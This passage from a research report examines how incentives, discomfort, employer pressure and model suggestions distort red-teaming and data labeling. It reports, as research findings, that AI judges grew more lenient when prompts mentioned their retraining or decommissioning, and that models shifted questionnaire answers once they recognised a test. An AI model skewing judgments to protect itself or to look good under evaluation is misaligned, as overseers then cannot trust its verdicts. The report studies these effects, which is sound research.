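To find out how much the criterion matters, they applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models, and the first author labeled the responses by hand. One model's attack success rate was 1.9% under one evaluator and 7.7% under another. These two evaluators also disagreed about which model was easier to attack, while the first author's labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%).

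All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 responses (89%). They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human had labeled as successes. As in the Norwegian voting survey, the high overall agreement mostly reflected easy cases.

Wan and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to errors, such as an evaluator that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it comes from ambiguity, since "Did the model do what the attacker asked?" and "Could the answer hurt anyone?" are different questions. In one case, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. A red-teamer and a judge could disagree in the same way even if neither was trying to please anyone.

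Human judges can also lack the knowledge to assess an answer. The annotator could check whether computer code would work, but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Ganguli and colleagues similarly didn't know whether their workers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or drugs. A red-teamer who can't tell whether instructions would work may count them as a success because they look dangerous.

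### What the payment rewards

Ganguli and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. A worker who completed two sets an hour earned $15 to $19, and faster workers earned more. Pay didn't depend on whether the attacks worked, so workers had a reason to hurry but no direct financial reason to exaggerate their success.

Some workers took shortcuts by reusing a single formula with small changes, which let them produce many attempts with little thought. The researchers reasonably link this to the payment scheme, but they didn't compare randomly assigned schemes, so we don't know how much of the repetition hourly pay would have prevented. The reviewers, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, did earn an hourly rate, of at least $20. The researchers chose hourly pay for them partly because quotas can add to the stress of reading harmful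 material.

In other exercises, Feffer and colleagues found payments ranging from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Some competitions offer prize money, and some give more points for succeeding in fewer turns. A prize for each success encourages people to persist, but also to claim doubtful successes if they judge their own work. The organizers of the competition that supplied the UK AI Security Institute's instructions avoided this problem by reviewing the entries.

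Prizes can also narrow what red-teamers look for. Suppose a red-teamer expects two successes an hour from a familiar weakness and one every five hours from an unexplored area. If every success earns the same amount, the familiar weakness pays ten times as much per hour. She can report every result honestly and still never try the unexplored area. A project could pay by the hour for exploration and add a bonus only for types of failure that nobody has reported before, as long as someone other than the red-teamer decides what is new.

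Feffer and colleagues found that some real red-teaming instructions appeal to people's wish to make AI safer, but their simulations didn't test the effect of these appeals. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with medical images suggests that a worthy purpose mainly makes people do more work. In red-teaming, it could also make people feel they have let the project down if they find nothing.

### Writing as somebody else

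The clearest sign that discomfort limits red-teamers' search comes from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 11 industry practitioners wrote personas, short descriptions of real or imaginary users, which a program then used to rewrite test prompts. Ten practitioners wrote at least one persona about themselves.

Participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote in the first person. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The only participant who never wrote about themselves preferred a fictional character. Deng and colleagues conclude that the third person gave people psychological distance from what they produced.

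This could reflect concern about self-image, social image or both, since participants thought aloud during the sessions and so had an audience. The personas also differed in content. When people described themselves, they mentioned hobbies such as cooking and hiking, while their fictional characters included a spy who spoke three languages. A spy is a more natural starting point for extreme requests than a hiker, regardless of which pronoun the writer uses.

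The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and didn't randomly assign them to write in the first or third person. The results are a reason to run an experiment, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is. Deng and colleagues point out that distance may also have a drawback, because fictional characters can lead red-teamers away from the problems that ordinary users have.

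*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. It cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. If success makes red-teamers wonder what is wrong with them, they have a motive to stop early or avoid certain subjects. This is an inference from how people say they feel, since nobody measured whether those feelings changed what they tried.

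Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from professions with similar demands. Actors step out of a role after a performance and talk about how it felt. Red-teamers could do the same, use separate accounts for the work, or think of the malicious user they play as another person. Trauma therapists find meaning in belonging to a wider effort, and red-teamers could see their work as part of a shared mission to keep people safe.

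These ideas are sensible but untested on red-teamers. Stepping out of role seems unlikely to bias the results, and may help people explore topics they would otherwise avoid. A shared mission might reduce shame about writing harmful requests, but it might also make people more eager to report that they found something.

Not everyone finds the work distressing. In a survey by Ganguli and colleagues, reviewers gave "ashamed" an average rating of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the average comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, who received the survey through the same chat channel they used to talk to the research staff. Unhappy reviewers may have kept quiet or answered politely. The reviewers were also reading other people's attacks, which may be easier than writing them.

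Protecting participants from discomfort can leave a model with less training data on sensitive topics. Glaese and colleagues let participants skip sensitive rules without penalty and limited how much data they collected on such topics. Training didn't reduce their model Sparrow's violations of its rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice, all of which had less data. They list the smaller amount of data as one possible cause, along with misleading search results and raters who didn't know the rules. Projects should still protect participants, but they should plan another way to cover the missing topics.

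### When the employer would rather not know

A red-teamer inside a company may feel pressure to report less. They are told to find failures, but if the product team wants to launch on time, they may infer that the requester would prefer fewer reports.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming, including engineers, product managers and outside contractors. They report that organizational resistance and inertia weaken the work, and that vulnerable red-teamers are marginalized. They also found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release.

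These interviews are useful for identifying pressures on red-teamers, but they can't show how common those pressures are or how many findings they suppress. A team can also miss a harm even if every member reports honestly, because nobody on the team recognizes it or they have no time to study the people who will use the product. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women.

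Ren and colleagues review earlier research describing how raising ethical concerns can be personally risky for employees, especially those from marginalized backgrounds. Debriefing won't remove this risk. A company would have to ensure that the people who decide a red-teamer's pay or promotion don't benefit when fewer failures are reported.

### Separating the search from the verdict

The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the red-teamer who made the attack judge whether it succeeded. The judge shouldn't see the red-teamer's rating or know which model produced the answer. If judges receive only claimed successes, they can guess which verdict the red-teamer expects, so the project should mix in unsuccessful attempts and ordinary conversations. The red-teamer can explain what she was looking for, but judges should give one verdict before reading her explanation and another after,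 to show where it changed their judgment.

A project should record every attempt, including its topic, how long it took and why the red-teamer stopped. Otherwise, "no failures found" could mean that the model is safe or that nobody looked. If nobody has tried a topic, the true success rate of attempts on it could be anything. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 failed attempts, the limit falls to about 1%.

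Counting attempts also helps distinguish skill from persistence. In Deng and colleagues' study, participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts tended to have a higher number of successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79). One participant made nine edits and had four successes, while another made three and had none. The first may have been better at finding weaknesses, but also had more chances.

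Red-teamers should be able to mark a topic as declined without giving a reason or losing pay. The project can then assign it to someone else, or to an automated attacker, and report how much of the topic remains untested. The developer learns much less from a blank entry, because it could result from discomfort, lack of interest or an oversight.

Published results should include the instructions, the payment scheme and the criterion for success. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions. If publishing the exact wording could help attackers, they recommend describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions instead. Wan and colleagues recommend checking an automatic evaluator against a small set of human labels, and trying more than one evaluator before comparing models.

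None of this would measure how much the role itself inflates reports of harm. To measure that, a project could show finished conversations to people who had no part in writing them. It would tell a random half of these judges that their team's job is to find failures, and the other half that their job is to check whether reported failures are real. Everyone would get the same definition of harm and the same pay. If the first group called 40% of the attacks successful and the second 35%, the role would account for the five-point gap, because the groups were otherwise treated the same.

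With 20 conversations per person and the same assumptions as in the earlier designs, each group would need about 143 people to detect such a difference. A third group that judges its own attempts would show how much further those ratings differ, although some of that difference could come from people knowing their own intentions.

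## What changes when language models suggest the labels or assign them?

People who see a language model's suggested labels tend to adopt them, even when a task has no single right answer. Having a model assign the labels avoids human annotators' fatigue and worry about losing work, but the labels then depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model. In one experiment, the estimated share of tweets containing hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53% for the same tweets and definitions.

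Many models also lean toward answers that people consider respectable. Researchers call this social desirability bias, by analogy with the bias in people, although its cause in models must be different.

### Three ways a suggestion can work

Suppose a labeler would have rated a joke 40 out of 100 for harm, but she sees a language model's suggested rating of 80 and reports 50. The suggestion may have anchored her, since people tend to stay close to the first number they consider, even an arbitrary one. It may have given her useful information, for example by pointing her to an insult she had missed. In that case her own view y* is now 50, and she reports it faithfully. Or she may have taken the suggestion as a sign of what the requester expects. Then y* is still 40, and the extra ten points are a demand effect.

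If a suggested label acts as an anchor, it should influence an annotator even when she knows it is random. If she treats it as information, it should influence her more when it comes from a more accurate source. If it creates a demand effect, its influence should depend on whether the requester seems to endorse it.

### Suggestions when there is no right answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York and 20 possible themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, presented to one group as "Suggested tags", to another as "Suggested tags from AI", and to the third as answers already highlighted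 on the screen.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five labelers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the presentation. All five labelers chose 8% of GPT-4's themes in the control group and 38% when the answers were already highlighted. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 when people saw text suggestions, so an analyst would have drawn a different conclusion about the community.

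A majority vote can magnify a change in individual answers. If each of five labelers independently accepts a suggestion with probability 0.45, at least three accept it 41% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.70, at least three accept it 84% of the time. The real labelers didn't all have the same probability for every theme, but the example shows that the typical labeler's answers may have changed much less than the majority's.

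Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were identical in both cases, so its score rose only because people who saw its suggestions chose labels closer to its answers. The same happened with suggestions from Llama 3.1.

People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they weren't just clicking through.

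Uptake was high both for the plain "Suggested tags" and in the version that mentioned AI. This is some evidence against a demand effect, because people who took the plain tags for the requester's own answers should have found them easier to reject after learning that an AI wrote them. But people may have assumed that the plain tags came from an AI too, and a requester who displays an AI's answers may seem to approve of them. Anchoring and information also fit the results. With 20 themes to consider, labelers probably overlook some, and a reminder could improve their labels. Without expert labels for comparison, we can't tell how often the suggestions improved them.

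### Suggestions that can be wrong

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures taken from ten tables in company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these values themselves so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

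- whether people who rejected a value had to enter the right one
- whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75

People rejected fewer values, both correct and incorrect, when they had to supply a replacement. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for personal characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a meaningful difference.

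A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics.

A skeptic isn't always the better hire, because who is more accurate depends partly on how many values are wrong. The researchers scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values, so rejecting everything would have been right 57% of the time and accepting everything 43%. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct values, while a more trusting person catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. On these seven tables, the skeptic would be slightly more accurate (70% against 69%). If only a tenth of the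 values were wrong, the trusting person would be more accurate (78% against 70%).

The experiment can't separate the three explanations, because every participant saw suggestions. The opening errors could have helped separate them, since people who use suggestions as information should trust them less after three mistakes in a row. But participants may not have noticed the mistakes, since they caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. The effect of having to enter a replacement suggests that people also accept suggestions because agreeing is less work.

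*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts who saw a model's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on items the model got wrong. Search results alone neither helped nor hurt. People therefore don't seem to be swayed by just any evidence they are shown, though they may have ignored the search results because reading them takes effort.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which three unassisted raters correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a trade. Three other raters saw a model's reasons for each answer, but not the model's confidence in either, and all three answered incorrectly. They were also less confident than the unassisted raters. It's hard to call this a demand effect if the raters couldn't see which answer the model favored. The researchers also chose the example because assistance had failed, so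 it may not be typical.

People don't always accept a model's suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), labelers of ambiguous videos left only 24% of a model's suggested segments unchanged and switched 32% of the labels between "normal" and "abnormal". But they never deleted a segment, so the model may still have influenced how they divided the videos.

### Four prompts for the same tweets

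When a model assigns the labels itself, the prompt replaces the instructions given to human annotators. Kotte, whose audit found both missed offenses and false alarms, tested three open models on six kinds of labels with four prompts. The neutral prompt described the labels as being for a research dataset. The safety prompt described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and as being evaluated for alignment with human values. A depersonalized prompt called the model a text-classification function, and a reasoning prompt allowed brief reasoning before the answer.

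The table shows the share of tweets that each model labeled as hate speech or as opposed to abortion. According to the dataset's own labels, the correct figures are 43.0% and 67.5%.

| Label and model | Neutral | Safety | Depersonalized | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hate speech: Qwen | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
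| Opposed to abortion: Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Opposed to abortion: Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Opposed to abortion: Qwen | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

No prompt fixed the errors. All three models flagged slightly less hate speech when the prompt reminded them about safety. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports a similar tendency in three models that judged unsafe content. When the prompt mentioned consequences such as retraining or decommissioning, the judges were more lenient or didn't change in 58 of 72 comparisons.

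Zephyr's perfect 43.0% is an accident. With the neutral prompt, it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors happened to cancel:

0.43 × (1 − 0.316) + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.43

With the reasoning prompt, the model missed 20.2% of the hateful tweets. It labeled 47.0% of all tweets as hateful, so it must have wrongly flagged about 22% of the non-hateful ones. Both kinds of error became less common, yet the estimated share of hate speech moved further from the true share. A project that chose its prompt by comparing those shares would have picked the prompt that made more errors of both kinds.

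All three models underestimated opposition to abortion with every prompt, by 14 to 43 percentage points, and used the "no stance" label too often. Kotte calls this neutrality bias. It could come from training that discourages taking sides or from a failure to recognize implied opinions. The audit covers 280 tweets about abortion, and its 7-billion-parameter models are far weaker than the best models of 2026. The models also differ from each other in several ways, so Kotte doesn't attribute the errors to any particular kind of training.

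Example answers in a prompt can affect a model's judgments more than a description of its role does. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that judged answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the model accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. An equal majority of rejections had no such effect, so adding rejections to the prompt may not correct a lenient judge.

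### Repeatable labels that depend on the design

A project might run its model several times and take consistent answers as a sign of quality. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested how much this proves. They gave seven models the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on screen layouts, and kept the definitions the same. They combined three choices into twelve task designs:

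- asking about offensive language first, asking about hate speech first, or asking about each in a separate request
- showing tweets one at a time or in batches of six
- asking for labels alone or with a confidence score

Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design. This produced 755,999 usable labels for offensive language and the same number for hate speech.

Three runs of the same model with the same design agreed closely (median kappa 0.91). When the same model labeled the same tweets under a different design, the median fell to 0.76. That comparison used each model's most common answer from its three runs, so random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the drop. The models' agreement with the majority of human labelers was lower still, at 0.54.

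Reiter and colleagues calculated how uncertain an estimated share becomes as they count more of these choices as sources of error. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points, and each row also includes the sources in the rows above it.

| Source of uncertainty | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets are in the sample | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
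| Task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

For hate speech, the total variance is 110.6 times the variance from sampling alone. The estimate from 3,000 tweets is therefore about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 27 tweets (3,000 / 110.6) with no other source of error. Labeling more tweets under the same design would hardly reduce that uncertainty. The figure applies to someone who could reasonably have picked any of these models and designs. A project that only compares two groups of tweets, using one model and one design for both, may be affected much less.

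No simple correction works for every model. Showing models tweets in batches lowered the share they labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points, but it raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for confidence scores, which were meant to help assess the labels, raised the share labeled offensive by 2.3 points. The scores were off by 5 to 10 points as predictions of how often a label matched the model's other labels, and by 16 to 22 points as predictions of how often it matched an individual person's.

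Models were more sensitive to the design of the labeling task than people were. The spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. These figures leave out the designs that asked for confidence, which the human labelers never saw. The comparison is rough because the human and model designs weren't the same.

Asking both questions together raised the share of tweets that models called offensive by 2.7 points, but lowered it for people. This fits the idea that people were saving effort, since a model has no clicks to avoid. The models' sensitivity also isn't evidence of social desirability bias, because nothing about a batch of six tweets suggests which answer is more respectable.

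### Simulated people and familiar tests

Researchers also ask models to answer as if they were people. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. In 2023, they gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire, either one question at a time or in batches. With 20 questions in a prompt instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more agreeable, conscientious, open and outgoing, and less neurotic. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile.

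Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the questionnaire from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements can't explain all of it.

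*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) suggests another interpretation. O'Malley had four models answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and questionnaire, the answers indicated better health when the model saw the whole questionnaire than when it saw each question separately. For example, GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

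But the average in the general population is only about 3, so the "desirable" answers were more realistic. All 14 shifts brought the model's average closer to the published human average. A model that recognizes a questionnaire may be better at predicting how people usually score on it, which could explain the shifts without any tendency to look good. O'Malley treats the human averages only as a rough guide and notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of showing the questions together.

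*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared simulated people with real ones more directly. The researchers created 5,441 profiles based on respondents to a US election survey, with details such as age, race and political views. Three language models answered ten of the survey's questions for each profile. For nine of those questions, the researchers classified one end of the answer range as socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance.

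They measured the bias as a gap from −1 to 1. For a question with unordered answers, the gap is the share of simulated people who chose the desirable answer minus the share of real people who did. The gap averaged 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini, so all three models gave the desirable answer too often.

Asking more neutrally what "this respondent" would think brought the answers of Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini closer to those of real people on average, but only Llama 8B's improvement was clear enough to generalize beyond these nine questions. Llama 70B's answers moved slightly further away. An introduction promising that nobody would judge the answers, a standard technique with human respondents, increased GPT-4.1 mini's average distance from the real answers by 0.065.

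On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the gap may partly measure the models' political lean. A model with a gap of zero would still reproduce any social desirability bias in the real respondents' answers.

### Removed, moved or inherited?

If social desirability bias comes from training, models should show more of it after developers train them to be helpful and harmless. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. In one of its four experiments, Germans imagined being landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. They rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than otherwise identical men who weren't transgender. The base version of Llama 70B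 rated transgender women 0.18 points lower than those men, while the instruction-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher.

The favorable answers didn't extend to less direct tests, in which the same models tended to rely on stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger responses learned during later training. That would be a kind of inherited social desirability bias, since the model gives a respectable answer only where the topic is obvious.

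The evidence is mixed, though. The base version of Mistral already favored transgender women by 0.17 points, and further training hardly changed this. Base models also gave many unusable answers. Weeber and colleagues didn't train any models or know what was in the training data, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause.

None of these studies traced a model's bias back to the people who labeled its training data. Labelers who choose respectable answers could pass that preference on through RLHF, but the bias could also come from the rules developers write to discourage prejudice or from the slant of the text that models learn from. A direct test would have two groups of labelers compare the same answers, one believing their choices were anonymous and the other expecting others to see them, and then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices.

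For now, there is much better evidence that bias moves into the prompt, because researchers have changed prompts while keeping the model and the items the same. Replacing people with a model removes fatigue, embarrassment and the fear of losing work, but the requester's expectations can still enter through the examples and instructions she writes. A model that follows these consistently will repeat the same error across the whole dataset.

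## How can a project tell whether its labels are distorted?

Asking labelers the same question twice reveals inconsistent answers, but it doesn't catch a labeler who gives the same wrong answer both times because it sounds respectable. To detect demand effects or social desirability bias, a project has to vary the pressure on labelers to answer a certain way and check whether their answers change.

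### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a rating reflects a preference before combining it with others. They distinguish four types of answer. A non-attitude carries no information about what the labeler values. A constructed preference is one she forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording might produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or the scale. A genuine preference is a view she really holds, even if she hasn't fully settled it.

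The researchers looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and classified each case by reading it.

| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
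| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

These counts don't show how common each type is among ordinary ratings, because the researchers looked only at large discrepancies. The classification also depends on what they could imagine people having preferences about. They classified all 18 discrepancies on greetings and similar remarks as non-attitudes, but a person might like a cheerful greeting one day and find it irritating the next.

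It's also unclear how often people contradict themselves in PRISM. In the main analysis, 20% of the 683 pairs of near-identical items have scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the share is 55% of 43,933 pairs.

### Testing consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests:

- **Time.** Repeat an item after a delay. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
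- **Wording.** Rephrase an item without changing its substance. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- **Order.** Swap the positions of two answers. If the labeler's choice changes, she may be saving effort or anchoring on what she sees first.
- **Related items.** Compare her ratings of different items that involve the same value. If they don't fit together, she may have no coherent view.

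For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In 17% of comparisons within these three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for the two requests to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

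But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed. The reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, which suggests many people saw a real difference between them. The app prompts had almost the same average (48 and 49), so the large individual gaps there are better evidence of unstable judgments.

The overall inconsistency figure for PluriHarms is harder to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues count 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) as inconsistent because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. However, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that they thought people should rate differently, such as a mild and a graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of these, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, so nearly half of the 240 supposed inconsistencies are sensible distinctions.

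### What happens when inconsistent labelers are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each labeler an inconsistency ratio for each topic, such as self-harm or privacy, if she had rated at least five prompts about it:

ratio = variance of her ratings within the topic / variance of the same number of her ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the topic as across the whole dataset, while a ratio near 0 means she rates everything on the topic about the same.

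They report that removing highly inconsistent labelers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of labelers, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

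For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five labelers per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of labelers flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Even so, changing one label in nine could alter what a safety filter learns to block.

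A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't compare answers to the same question. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on similar topics. Suppose one labeler gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-injury and 10 to every prompt about money. Her ratings don't vary within either topic, so her ratio is 0. Another labeler gives 90 to dangerous prompts and 10 to harmless ones, whatever the topic. Her ratio is close to 1, so a filter based on the ratio would remove her, even though she is reading more carefully than the first labeler.

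This may also help explain why the "consistent" labelers were stricter. People who condemn everything on a sensitive topic have both low ratios and high average ratings.

### Consistent but distorted

A wish to look decent can make a labeler's ratings more consistent. Suppose her private rating of a joke is 30 on Monday and 50 on Friday, but she thinks a decent person would say 80. If she reports the average of her private rating and 80, she reports 55 on Monday and 65 on Friday. Her reports differ by 10 points, so they pass a consistency test that allows a difference of 15, while her private ratings differ by 20 and would fail it.

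A project that keeps only consistent labelers may select people who protect their image. Ghafouri and colleagues report that consistent labelers are stricter, and take this as a sign that lenient ratings are less reliable. But if strict ratings are more socially acceptable, a stable social desirability bias could produce the same pattern.

Repeated items are still useful for finding careless or random answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends them especially for subjective tasks, where people can reasonably disagree with each other but each person should answer consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were in meaning on a five-point scale, and agreement between them was low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.33). Yet when they saw some pairs again much later,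 with the texts in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Random answers would also fall within one point on about half of the repeats (13 of the 25 possible combinations), so only a series of such matches is good evidence of stable judgments.

People can also change their answers because they have learned something. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Two annotators' new scores correlated 0.68 with each other but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. They seem to have moved toward a shared standard, perhaps because they understood the task better or had worked out what the requester wanted.

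Repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a project that buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough measure of an individual's consistency. If a labeler matches her earlier answer on 16 of 20 items, her long-run match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

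### Testing whether demand could reverse a ranking

Demand treatments can reveal a bias that repeated items miss. Suppose a project wants to know which of two models gives more harmful answers. It tells a random half of its labelers that the researchers expect high harm ratings and the other half that they expect low ones. These are the invented average ratings:

| | High ratings expected | Low ratings expected |
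|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 | 49 |
| Model B | 50 | 43 |

The bounds described earlier allow demand to affect each model's ratings differently, so the true difference could be anywhere from 49 − 50 = −1 to 57 − 43 = 14. The project can't rule out that model B is slightly more harmful, so the ranking is uncertain.

Suppose labelers who get no cue give model A an average harmfulness rating of 53 and model B an average of 46. For model B to be more harmful, they would have to be adding about four points to model A's ratings and taking about four off model B's. This could happen if they know that model A belongs to a competitor and think the requester wants it to look bad. It's much less likely if they can't tell which model wrote an answer.

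If demand pushes both models' ratings the same way, the project can compare the models under the same cue. Model A is rated more harmful under both cues, by 57 − 50 = 7 points and 49 − 43 = 6 points. If each average has an independent standard error of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller difference runs from about 3 to 9, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

De Quidt and colleagues show that this comparison removes the bias only if labelers have the same belief about what the requester wants when rating either model, and that belief affects both models' ratings equally.

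A cue that overrides all other hints would make the beliefs equal, but a project can't verify that a cue is this strong. It can make equal beliefs more plausible by hiding the models' names, mixing their answers in random order and using the same instructions for both. Raters could still recognize a model by its style.

The project can test whether labelers respond equally to the cues for both models by comparing the cues' effects, which are 8 points for model A and 7 for model B. If the effects were 15 and 3, the cues would be changing model A's ratings much more, perhaps because more of its answers are borderline. De Quidt and colleagues then suggest averaging the two same-cue differences, which would give 6.5 in the original example. This works if high and low cues move ratings by about the same amount in opposite directions.

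Weaker cues don't fully equalize beliefs, but they still reduce the bias when labelers have opposite hints about the two models, provided the cues are strong enough for the bounds to be valid. If the hints point the same way for both models and the cue points the other way, using the same cue may not help.

The project may not need extra labelers. De Quidt and colleagues found similar bounds when the same people repeated a task with a cue and when separate groups got different cues. Labelers could therefore read a cue at the end of the project and then rate a few items again.

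Demand treatments don't detect social desirability bias, but this bias may not matter for a ranking if it affects the labels for both models equally. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that conditions distort a comparison when they change what seems desirable or how much people think about it. For example, one model might begin its answers with a warning about respect, which could remind labelers to look respectful.

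### Changing the instructions and asking what people noticed

A project can also randomly assign labelers to one of two versions of the instructions. If the groups label the same items differently, the wording must have made a difference. The cause could be a framing effect, a changed interpretation, less effort or a demand effect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labelers about how they understood the criteria, which could help identify changes in interpretation. Comparing the groups won't reveal any bias that both versions produce equally.

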